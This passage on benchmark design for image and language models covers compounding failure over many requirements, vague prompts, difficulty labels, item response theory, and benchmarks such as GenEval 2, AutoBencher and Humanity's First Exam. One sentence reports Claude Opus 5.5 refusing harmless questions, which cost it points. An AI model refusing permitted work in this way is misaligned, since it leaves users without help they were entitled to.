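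This arithmetic applies only when a single error fails the whole output. If the output gets credit for the share of requirements it meets, the expected score is $p$ for any $k$. Kamath and colleagues calculate both kinds of score. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", Flux.1-dev got the objects, colour, material and position right but both numbers wrong. A judge model answered one question for each of the seven requirements, and its confidence in the correct answers averaged 0.71. The geometric mean, which a single near-zero value can greatly reduce, was 0.01.

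### When independence fails

Requirements often depend on each other. If the generator leaves out the dog, it also fails to make the dog brown and to put it beside the sofa. Because such failures cluster in the same outputs, the share of fully correct outputs is higher than $p^k$. If all the requirements succeed or fail together, the share is $p$.

Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. A seventh flamingo leaves less room in an image for the croissants behind it, and a product description may not be able to be both brief and complete. If each of $k$ requirements is met in a share $p$ of outputs, the share of fully correct outputs is lowest when failures overlap as little as possible. That minimum is $1 - k(1-p)$, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For $p = 0.95$ and $k = 10$, the share can be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95, and it is about 0.60 if failures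 are independent.

Finally, $p$ itself may change with $k$. A system that reliably follows one instruction may overlook it among twenty.

GenEval 2 can be used to check the formula. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of requirements $k$ from three to ten. A template combines 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers two to seven, mostly at random, into scenes such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. Annotators marked each requirement separately for about 50 pictures per generator at each value of $k$. The table compares the percentage of pictures that met every requirement with the percentage the formula predicts from each generator's overall success rate on single requirements, which was 84.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 82.0% for Qwen-Image.

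| Requirements | Gemini, observed | Gemini, $p^k$ | Qwen-Image, observed | Qwen-Image, $p^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 60 | 58 | 55 |
| 4 | 58 | 51 | 46 | 45 |
| 5 | 42 | 43 | 40 | 37 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| 7 | 18 | 31 | 10 | 25 |
| 8 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 12 | 22 | 4 | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 14 |

Up to six requirements, the formula is surprisingly accurate, with errors of at most 7 points. Beyond six, both generators mostly do worse than it predicts. The results are noisy because each entry is based on only 50 pictures, but chance alone would rarely produce Gemini's two correct pictures out of 50 when the expected number is nine.

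Each requirement seems to become harder to meet when the picture has to meet many others. The longest prompts may also contain more of the hard kinds of requirement, but that doesn't seem to explain the 4% on its own. Gemini drew the right object 99.0% of the time, but the right number of objects only 70.1% of the time and the right position 70.2%. Multiplying the rates for each kind of requirement in "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" gives 22%.

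The failure rate also depends on what the requirements are, so two prompts with the same $k$ can have very different failure rates. On the original GenEval, where no prompt has more than four requirements by the same rule, people judged 93.1% of Gemini's pictures correct. On GenEval 2, Gemini failed 42% of the prompts with three requirements. GenEval 2 asks for up to seven of an object, compared with at most four in GenEval, and adds materials and patterns to the colours. These results date from December 2025, and newer generators may well have a higher $p$.

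Written instructions show more directly how $k$, the number of requirements, affects $p$, the chance of meeting each one. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. When a prompt stated one requirement, two language models from 2024 met it 98.7% of the time on average. When a prompt stated 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama-3.3-70B. If each requirement were met independently, a model would meet all 19 about 78% of the time at a rate of 98.7%, but only about 5% of the time at 85.0%.

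A few of the requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other formatting rules. But the models also did worse on many requirements that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

### Quality, diversity and consistency in images

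Specificity and complexity affect more than whether an output is correct. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2026) measured how attractive pictures were, how much pictures for the same prompt differed, and how well they matched the prompt. The paper defines complexity as the amount of detail in a prompt or the specificity of its concepts, which combines specificity and complexity, but its three experiments changed different things.

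| Prompts based on | What changed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CC12M, a collection of web images | Captions with a median length of 1, 2, 5 or 8 words | 5,000 prompts per level, 20 pictures each |
| ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs | Narrower categories, such as working dog, sled dog and Siberian husky | 1,000 classes, 50 pictures each |
| DCI, a set of images with long captions written by people | Added sentences, up to 100 words | 5,398 prompts, 50 pictures each |

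The ImageNet experiment comes closest to changing specificity alone, because every prompt has the form "Image of a ..." and names one thing. In the other two experiments, specificity and complexity rise together.

Diversity fell as the short captions grew longer and as the categories became narrower. With the long captions, it fell and then levelled off, at around 30 words for most models. Pictures also matched their prompts less well in all three experiments. Attractiveness changed little in the experiments with short prompts, especially for the newest model. With the long captions, it rose and then gradually declined.

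Pictures of Siberian huskies should vary less than pictures of working dogs, so a fall in diversity with a more specific prompt isn't a fault in itself. Real photographs provide a baseline for how much variation to expect. Photographs that matched the web captions were more varied than generated pictures under ordinary settings, and the gap was somewhat wider for the vaguest captions. A benchmark with only specific prompts would therefore understate how repetitive a generator is.

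The drop in how well generated pictures matched their prompts is harder to interpret. Photographs also scored lower on the more complex captions, because Zhang and colleagues had matched them to captions by automatic similarity, which was imperfect. The generated pictures weren't matched this way, but because the photographs' scores fell too, it is hard to say how large a drop should count as a generator's failure. The ImageNet result also shows that scores can fall even when a prompt names only one thing, so an effect of specificity can look like an effect of complexity.

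Zhang and colleagues also suggest why vague prompts might be hard for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained small models on four clusters of points representing white cats, black cats, white dogs and black dogs. One model learned only the four full descriptions and then had to produce "cat", meaning a white cat *or* a black cat. Another learned only single words and then had to produce "black dog", meaning black *and* dog.

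At each step, a diffusion model estimates a direction $v(y \mid c)$ in which to move a noisy picture $y$ so that it fits the description $c$. For "cat", the correct direction is a weighted average over the two kinds of cat,

$$v(y \mid \text{cat}) = \sum_i \frac{P(y \mid c_i)}{\sum_j P(y \mid c_j)}\, v(y \mid c_i),$$

but the model has learned only the directions, not the probabilities that make up the weights. "Black dog" needs no such weights if colour and species are independent:

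$$v(y \mid \text{black dog}) = v(y) + [v(y \mid \text{black}) - v(y)] + [v(y \mid \text{dog}) - v(y)].$$

The results depended on guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. With strong guidance, the "cat" points landed between the two clusters, where there was almost no training data. Their divergence from the correct distribution was 23.78, compared with 0.93 for "black dog". Without extra guidance, the figures were 1.20 and 1.51, so "cat" was no harder by this measure. Image generators normally use guidance, so the explanation may still apply to them. However, four clusters of points are much simpler than real pictures, and real generators train on both short and long captions.

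### How benchmarks label complexity

Benchmarks define complexity differently, and some call it difficulty. *ResearchRubrics* labels its 101 research tasks for breadth, depth and exploration. Exploration is the opposite of specificity. It is low if the prompt leaves nothing open, medium if it leaves one or two factors open, and high if it leaves three or more open. In one prompt labelled high, someone who wants to change to a career with strong future growth asks what to consider. If that person added their skills, salary and location, the task would have more requirements but a lower exploration label. Summing the three labels would partly cancel out the change. *ResearchRubrics* avoids this by reporting them separately.

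Its other two axes, breadth and depth, improve on a single count of requirements. Breadth can be one topic, two to five, or more than five. Depth can be one reasoning step, two or three, or four or more, where later steps depend on earlier ones. A picture of ten unrelated objects could have as many requirements as a row of ten flags in which each flag depends on the one before, but an early mistake does more damage in the row of flags.

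*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,000 general image prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, into five levels. It calls these difficulty levels but defines them by what the prompts contain.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One or two concepts, with no modifiers or special constraints | 6.3% |
| 2 | Three or four concepts, simply described | 12.0% |
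| 3 | Five or six concepts and one or two constraints | 24.4% |
| 4 | Seven or more concepts and several constraints | 39.7% |
| 5 | Counter-intuitive reasoning, physical common sense, negation, complex interactions or intricate layouts | 17.6% |

Levels 1 to 4 measure complexity. Level 5 is about the kind of reasoning involved, so a prompt can reach it with very few requirements. "A breakfast table with no cups" has two concepts, but the negation puts it in level 5. A drop in a generator's score between levels 4 and 5 may therefore have nothing to do with the number of requirements. Level 4 also has no upper limit. If $p$ = 0.95 and the requirements are independent, a system would fully satisfy 70% of prompts with seven requirements and 36% of those with twenty, though both belong to level 4.

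The levels also don't account for specificity. About 60% of the prompts leave the artistic style open instead of specifying one with a phrase such as "in the style of Van Gogh". None of the definitions includes how often systems fail.

WeGenBench's checklist score wouldn't necessarily fall as prompts become more complex. The benchmark breaks each prompt into 2 to 20 yes-or-no questions, calculates the weighted share of correct answers, and averages these shares over prompts. Liang and colleagues average by prompt so that prompts with many questions don't dominate the total. Because the score gives partial credit, it follows $p$ rather than $p^k$. Measuring how often an image is entirely right also requires the all-or-nothing score.

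*DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets each prompt's complexity before the prompt is written. GPT-4o writes each prompt from one to six components: the main subjects, their appearance, the setting, motion and spatial relationships, the artistic format, and technical details of the rendering. Prompts with more components count as more complex, regardless of length. The benchmark, DyCoBench-1K, has 192 prompts and 822 pairs of images, and tests judge models, not image generators.

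Counting components is better than counting words, because padding a sentence doesn't change the label, but it is still a rough measure. "A fox, an owl, a badger and a hare" and "A fox running at night, in pencil" both have four requirements, but the first uses one component, the main subjects, and the second uses four. The number of components measures how many kinds of requirement a prompt has, which is useful for variety, but it can't replace $k$ in the formula.

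For the running example, the designers could write a checklist of requirements for every prompt and set the levels at one or two, three to five, and six or more. They should also record the exact count, because prompts with six and twelve requirements would otherwise look the same in the results.

### Scoring vague prompts

The prompt "a dog" gives a judge very little to check. If the judge only looks for a dog, nearly every modern generator will pass, so the prompt will provide almost no information. If the judge also rates how good the picture is, the rating will depend on preferences that aren't in the prompt, such as photographs over drawings or a plain background over a busy one. Two judges with different tastes could rank the same two generators in opposite orders.

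Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements for a task, then checked the answers against all 20. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out, but in 41.1% of cases they still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

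A score on a vague prompt partly measures how well a system's defaults match the judge's preferences. Those defaults can change without notice. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. A judge who likes such text would score the newer version lower, while one who prefers continuous prose might score it higher. People also disagree about which requirements are essential. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators thought it important. That rule is sensible for exploring what users might want, but it would be too lenient for deciding which requirements a response must meet to pass.

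One remedy is to write the preferences down before any system answers. *ResearchRubrics* has between 20 and 43 criteria per task, and many of them cover things a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The leading research agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, and one of the main reasons was that they missed implicit context. A written list lets graders apply the same standard to every system and lets readers dispute that standard. However, the criteria still reflect the judgment of the three people who worked on each task, who had strong science or engineering backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject.

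Written criteria don't make a judge model reliable, even when it judges only one criterion at a time. For DyCoBench-1K, one annotator proposed five criteria for each prompt and pair of images, and others edited the list until three in a row made no changes. When GPT-5 judged which image was better on a single criterion, or whether they tied, it agreed with people 58.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for overall preference. The two figures come from different numbers of image pairs, and the tests are hard because Qian and colleagues deliberately included cases where the preferred image changes with the criterion.

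Another remedy is to add the missing context, such as who is asking and why. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) did this with underspecified questions for language models, and it changed how the models compared with each other. The designers must then decide who sees the context. If both the system and the judge see it, the comparison is fair, but the prompt is no longer vague and belongs in a different cell. If only the judge sees it, a system can lose marks for failing to guess the context.

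According to research reviewed in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), conversational models may respond to an underspecified prompt by guessing, hedging, refusing or asking for clarification. If someone wants help planning a holiday, the best reply may be a question about their budget, but a scoring rule that expects a finished itinerary will give that reply zero. Designers need to decide in advance whether such replies can pass.

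To measure performance on vague prompts in real use, the judge can score the same output for several imagined users and average the results, weighting each kind of user by how common it is. If 70% of people who ask for "a dog" want a photograph and 30% want a drawing, a good photograph scores 0.7. This is fairer than relying on one judge's taste, but a generator gets the highest score by always producing the most popular kind of picture, which never satisfies the other 30%.

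Many image products show several pictures at once, so a generator could satisfy both groups, but scoring one picture per prompt doesn't measure this. If each picture is independently acceptable with probability $q$, at least one of $m$ pictures will be acceptable with probability $1-(1-q)^m$. When one acceptable picture is enough, a generator that succeeds half the time on every prompt scores 50% with one picture per prompt and 99.6% with eight. A generator that always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest scores 50% in both cases.

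With a vague prompt such as "a photo of a pink car", a fast image generator's pictures may all be correct and still show nearly the same car. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five fast generators with the slower ones they were derived from, drawing 256 pictures per prompt on four benchmarks. The fast generators did better with one picture per prompt, but as the number of pictures grew, the slower ones overtook them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. On three prompts that both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 always got right, the slower version's pictures differed from one another 2.5 to 3.4 times as much on average as the fast version's, by a standard measure of similarity.

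To detect this in the running example, the designers would need several pictures for each of the 162 low-specificity prompts. Generating four pictures for each of those prompts and one for each of the others would double the total number of pictures from 486 to 972.

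## Difficulty

Some tasks that are hard for people are easy for image generators, and vice versa. A painter would need weeks to imitate a photograph of a crowded market, while an image generator needs seconds. A child can put seven spoons on a table, but GenEval 2 showed that image generators often draw the wrong number of objects.

Difficulty is a relation between a prompt and a group of solvers. For a group $G$ of $m$ systems or people, the simplest measure is the average failure rate,

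$$d_G(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in G} s_j(x),$$

where $s_j(x)$ is the share of attempts at prompt $x$ on which solver $j$ succeeds. Reading the prompt tells the designers $x$ but not $G$. If two old generators fail a prompt nine times in ten and two new ones fail it once in ten, its difficulty is 0.9, 0.1 or 0.5, depending on which generators count.

Benchmark designers use the word for three different things.

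| Kind of difficulty | How designers get it | For "seven spoons on a table" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | An author or judge model reads the prompt and gives it a label | "Easy", because there is only one kind of object |
| Human | People attempt the task, or rate it from experience | How often people lay out the wrong number |
| Measured | Systems attempt the prompt and someone scores the outputs | How often generators draw the wrong number |

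Annotators' difficulty labels often disagree with how accurately models answer. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Annotators had labelled each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it needs, which is closer to complexity than to difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models. Random labels would produce that order for about two.

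Human judgements of difficulty are a better guide to measured difficulty, but not a good one. In *RIDE* (2025), 35 language models answered 2,000 mathematics questions that already had difficulty levels based on human judgement. The rank correlation between the level and the models' average accuracy was −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the level rose.

Measured difficulty also goes out of date. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) looked for signs of problem difficulty in the internal activity of 60 language models. As they trained a small model on mathematics, the signal for human-labelled difficulty grew stronger, while the signal for difficulty derived from other models' results weakened. They conclude that estimates based on model performance become misaligned as models improve. A label such as "hard" in the running example therefore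 needs a date and a list of generators.

### Item response theory

A failure rate depends on who took the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people or systems answering it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace the simplest version to Rasch in 1960 and the two-parameter version to Birnbaum in 1968. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a system succeeds on a prompt as

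$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b$ is the prompt's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the system succeeds half the time. The *discrimination* $a$ determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

| Ability minus difficulty | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
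| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 4 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With $a = 1$, systems one unit above and one unit below the prompt's difficulty succeed 73% and 27% of the time, so their results usually differ after a few such prompts. Systems four and five units above it succeed 98% and 99% of the time, so the prompt barely separates them. A prompt's *information*, $a^2P(1-P)$, measures how well it separates systems of similar ability, where $P$ is the probability of success. It is 0.25 for a system at the prompt's level and 0.018 for one four units above, so about 14 prompts that are four units too easy provide as much information as one that matches the system.

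A low $a$ can be a sign of a bad prompt. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of school pupils' answers, says that guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity often lower it. If the stored answer is wrong, $a$ can be negative, because the better systems fail more often.

Adding 10 to every ability $\theta$ and every difficulty $b$ changes none of the probabilities, so a difficulty of 1.5 cannot be interpreted until the designers fix the scale, usually by setting the average ability of some group to zero.

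Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this method to plain failure rates because it accounts for the capability of the models that fail a question. That matters when different models have answered different questions. But their basic version gives every question the same $a$. If every model answers every question equally often, this version ranks questions in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the distances between them.

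The formula also assumes that all systems find the same prompts hard. A prompt asking for a shop sign in Thai might be easy for one strong generator and nearly impossible for another. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles this by giving each model and each question a position on a map. The greater the distance between them, the lower the chance of success:

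$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_m - b_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert))},$$

where $z_m$ and $w_i$ are the positions of model $m$ and question $i$.

Translating a question can change how well it separates models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the discrimination, $a$, of the same mathematics problems in several languages. The average rank correlation between two languages was only 0.10, so a problem that separates models well in German may not do so in Japanese. Some of this disagreement could be estimation error, since $a$ is hard to estimate with few systems. A benchmark with 20 generators can probably sort its prompts into three levels of difficulty, but it can't support fine comparisons of $a$.

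### Difficulty and separability in AutoBencher

Designers also need to describe whole prompt sets. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, define two measures for this. If $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the accuracies of $m$ systems on a set and $\bar v$ is their average, then

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \max_j v_j, \qquad \text{separability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |v_j - \bar v|.$$

A prompt set's difficulty is the error rate of the best system on it, and its separability is the average distance of the systems' scores from their mean.

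| Set | System A | System B | System C | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 12% | 10% | 8% | 88% | 1.3 points |

The third set is by far the hardest and the worst at separating the systems. Because difficulty depends only on the best system, a single new release can turn a hard set into an easy one, even if every other system still fails it. Separability has a different weakness, because luck increases it. On 50 questions, many systems with the same true accuracy of 50% would show a separability of about 5.6 points if their errors were independent.

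AutoBencher is a program that searches for topics on which models do badly. GPT-4 proposes topics and writes questions using Wikipedia articles or mathematical software that the tested models can't access. It then receives the models' accuracy on each topic and proposes harder ones. Finally, AutoBencher picks the topic with the best combination of difficulty, separability and novelty. A topic is novel if earlier benchmarks don't predict how models rank on it.

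In history, this raised difficulty from 10.3% on human-written sets to 44.0% and separability from 3.1 to 4.2 points. In mathematics, difficulty rose from 38.6% to 51.4%, but separability fell from 17.8 to 12.2 points.

### Humanity's First Exam

People and language models find different things hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a paper from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

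The questions come in 136 families of four, and 58% of them include an image. Kelly and colleagues selected them in stages.

| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Collect simple mistakes by AI models from social media, expand them into 500 trial prompts, and group these by skill | 23 skills |
| Write new questions that are easy to explain, need no expertise and make a failure look absurd; keep those on which at least one of five models erred at least once in four tries | 321 questions |
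| Write four variants of each question, keeping only variants that at least one of seven models got wrong at least once | 315 families of five |
| Have four people answer each original question, and keep the family if at least three were right | 251 families |
| Check for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task | 136 families |
| Drop one variant from each family | 544 questions |

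Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, one answer drawn at random is correct with probability $c/6$, and four drawn at random are all correct with probability $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. With five correct answers, these probabilities are 83% and 33%. The strictest score is the product of the second probability across the four questions in a family, which is the chance that all 16 drawn answers are correct.

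| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strictest score. About 4 of those 29.4 points come from Opus refusing to answer harmless questions, which counts as failure.

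Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they nearly always get at least one of the 16 answers in a family right. That is a generous test, since one correct answer to any of the four questions is enough. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Those failures look like stable blind spots, while the rest look like inconsistency.

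The variants show that readers can tell little about a question's difficulty from its wording. The authors meant the four questions in a family to be equally hard, and people checked that the logic was the same. Yet in one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered it wrongly 78 times out of 108, compared with 11 times for the other three questions combined.

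People and models also had trouble with different subjects. People were right on 84% of the visual questions and 76% of those on mathematics and following procedures, whereas models averaged 83% and 98%. Across 19 skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models almost always got it right. People answered all 315 original questions, whereas the 18 models answered only those in the final 136 families. However, the five models used during writing showed the same order of subjects on all 315.

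"Easy for people" also needs some qualification. People working without calculators or search were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that survived. The 12 best models all had higher single-try scores on the full set. Nobody measured people's consistency, but if their errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Although the exam shows that models fail at surprising things, it isn't evidence that people are more reliable.

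### Judge models as predictors of difficulty

If judge models could predict difficulty, designers could label thousands of prompts without testing them. The best recent evidence comes from *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), which had 12 language models rate the difficulty of questions from two American medical licensing exams and compared the ratings with real candidates' results. Claude Opus 5 did best, with rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. The winning system in a 2024 competition on one of the exams reached about 0.25. But with correlations below 0.5, designers who used the ratings to sort questions into easy, medium and hard thirds would still misplace many of them.

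Xiong and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 study hundreds of questions with their true difficulties and write a guide to what makes a question hard. The guide listed misleading clues, several defensible options and facts that a candidate can't work out from the case, and it ruled out question length as a major factor. With the guide, all five commercial models ranked new questions by difficulty less accurately, some slightly and others considerably. The guide mostly led models to use more of the rating scale.

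Models also tend to underestimate difficulty. Without the guide, GPT-5.6 Luna rated one exam's questions at the 12th percentile of difficulty on average, when the true average is around the 50th. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found the same bias in several subjects, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models agreed with each other more than with the students' results, so averaging several judges would not remove the error. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), an older model, GPT-4o, labelled 321 of 385 hard programming problems as easy.

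The exam studies test whether models can predict what people find hard. A judge for an image-generation benchmark would have to predict which prompts are hard for other models, and success at predicting the difficulty of medical exam questions is weak evidence that it can. A judge's label seems reasonable as a first guess when writing prompts, but not as the reported difficulty.

### Adjusting difficulty in MorphoBench

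Designers can also change a question and see whether it becomes harder. In *MorphoBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,307 reasoning questions and made an easier version with helpful hints and a harder one with obscure or distracting hints. All seven models they tested did best on the easier version and worst on the harder one. GPT-5, for example, scored 52.2% on the easier version, 45.3% on the original and 37.7% on the harder one.

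Prompt writers can therefore shift measured difficulty in the intended direction, but adding a distracting hint also changes what the question tests. A model that fails the harder version may reason as well as before but rely on the misleading hint. Whether this matters depends on the use.

When a program generates the questions, designers can instead set difficulty by changing a parameter. In one MorphoBench task, a model has to work out the circuit inside a closed box from measurements at its terminals. Wang and colleagues set ten levels of difficulty by the number of terminals, but these levels tracked difficulty only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and not for OpenAI's o3. Gemini's accuracy fell from 75.9% at the first level to between 0% and 13% at the higher ones, below the 17% expected from guessing among six options. o3 scored 48.3% at the first level and 57.7% at the eighth, with no clear trend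 in between. Wang and colleagues suggest that o3's ability to use external tools may explain its results.

### Do harder prompts make a better benchmark?

Many designers throw out easy prompts. The argument for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. People use a benchmark to tell systems apart.
2. A prompt that every system passes can't tell them apart.
3. The strongest systems pass nearly all ordinary prompts.
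4. They fail harder prompts at different rates.
5. Therefore, replacing ordinary prompts with harder ones makes a better benchmark.

The second premise is true if each system gets one try. The third is true of many text tasks, though less so of image generation. The fourth holds only up to a point, because the item response formula is symmetrical. With $a = 1$, systems four and five units below a prompt's difficulty succeed 2% and 1% of the time, so the prompt separates them no better than it separates systems four and five units above, which succeed 98% and 99% of the time.

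Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions chosen because models of the time couldn't reliably answer them. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 513 of its questions to 29 models. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, so a sixth of the questions contributed nothing to the ranking. Engineering had the hardest questions by median difficulty and the lowest median discrimination, 0.77, compared with 2.63 for computer science. The questions also measured the strongest models less precisely than average ones. With so few models, the exact values changed from one run of the analysis to the next, but these patterns held.

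Even where harder prompts spread the scores out, the conclusion depends on assumptions that the list doesn't state. One is that the hard prompts don't favor any system. Designers usually find hard prompts by keeping those that some existing model failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two generators each pass 80% of prompts, always succeed or always fail on a given prompt, and fail independently. If the designers keep only the prompts that the first one failed, it will score 0% and the second will score 80%, although they are equally good.

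Selecting on the failures of several models reduces the effect but does not remove it. In Humanity's First Exam, 16 of the 18 tested models came out after data collection, so the authors could not have selected against them directly. But a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses. The seven models used for selection included three from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models took four of the top six places. OpenAI's models may be better, but the selection could also have helped them.

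A rule that keeps any prompt with at least one failure also keeps many prompts that the models usually get right. If five models try a prompt four times each, and every attempt has a 95% chance of success, at least one of the 20 attempts fails 64% of the time. As Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, questions selected this way are not a sample of everyday requests, so a score of 85% on them doesn't mean that a model fails 15% of simple tasks.

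The argument also assumes that a system's failures are its own fault. Flawed prompts look hard, so selecting for difficulty concentrates them. When Li and colleagues had people check AutoBencher's questions, about 5% had wrong answers, similar to the worst human-made datasets. In a set of 1,000 questions with that error rate, a model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly but fails every flawed one would fail 95 sound questions and 50 flawed ones. Flawed questions would make up 34% of its failures. If the model improved to 98% on the sound questions, it would fail only 19 of them, and the flawed share would rise to 72%. As models improve, a set selected for difficulty will therefore contain a larger share of flawed questions.

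The audit of Humanity's First Exam found a problem of similar size, with auditors rejecting 115 of the 251 families (46%) even after people had confirmed that the questions were easy. A designer who skips such an audit could rank systems by how often they match errors in the answer key. An easy first step is to check every prompt that strong systems fail as often as weak ones, because flawed prompts usually have low discrimination ($a$).

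The first premise is the weakest, because people use benchmarks to learn whether they can rely on a system for ordinary work, as well as to rank systems. A generator that fails one simple request in 50 and another that fails one in 1,000 differ by only 1.9 points, which hardly affects a ranking. For a shop that makes 10,000 product pictures a day, the difference is between 200 bad pictures and 10. If the designers removed the simple prompts because "everyone passes them", the benchmark can't measure this difference.

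Sun and colleagues place questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure the widest gap with no question in it. If a model gets better or worse only within that gap, no test based on the benchmark can reliably detect the change, however often the designers run the benchmark. A set with only hard questions has a gap covering all the easier levels. Eight of the 25 benchmarks they examined had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale.

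Humanity's First Exam also shows that simple questions can separate strong systems if the designers repeat each question and score how consistent the answers are. The margins of error grow, from 2.6 to 7.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap between that model and the leader grows by more.

This is a reason to keep the running example's 162 low-difficulty prompts and report their results separately. If a generator passes each of them once, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate for similar requests is still about 1.8%. Generating several pictures per prompt would expose occasional failures, but learning whether the true rate is closer to one in 1,000 would take thousands of different simple prompts.

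## Turning categories into prompts

Once the grid is finished, designers need to fill its cells with prompts. They can select requests that users have already made, have people or models write prompts to a quota, or give a language model one cell at a time and ask for a prompt that fits. Most real requests fall into a few popular cells, so selection leaves the other cells with few prompts. Written and generated prompts can fill those cells, but some of them will be requests nobody would ever make.

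### Selecting from real requests

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, a program that picks demanding prompts out of a large log. The main log came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The result was Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts for language models.

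1. Take 200,000 prompts and remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and anything not in English.
2. Convert each prompt to a numerical vector and cluster nearby vectors, which gives about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt against seven yes-or-no criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The number of criteria it meets is its quality score.
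4. Discard every prompt that scores below 6 and every topic with an average below 5. More than 500 topics remain.
5. Choose 250 of those topics at random and take two prompts from each.

A prompt must meet at least six of the seven criteria to pass. A physics exercise about an accelerating aeroplane passes because it misses only creativity. "Write a bedtime story about a shy dragon" needs neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving, so it can score at most 5 and fails. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may favour technical subjects. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75,000 of the prompts, only 17.9% met at least six criteria.

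BenchBuilder also treats specificity and complexity as entry requirements rather than as dimensions of a grid, so it excludes any prompt that is both vague and simple. Arena-Hard-Auto therefore can't show how a model's performance changes from vague prompts to specific ones. The second version of the benchmark, released in 2025, has 500 new prompts and a separate set of 250 creative-writing requests, which fills part of the gap left by the original filter.

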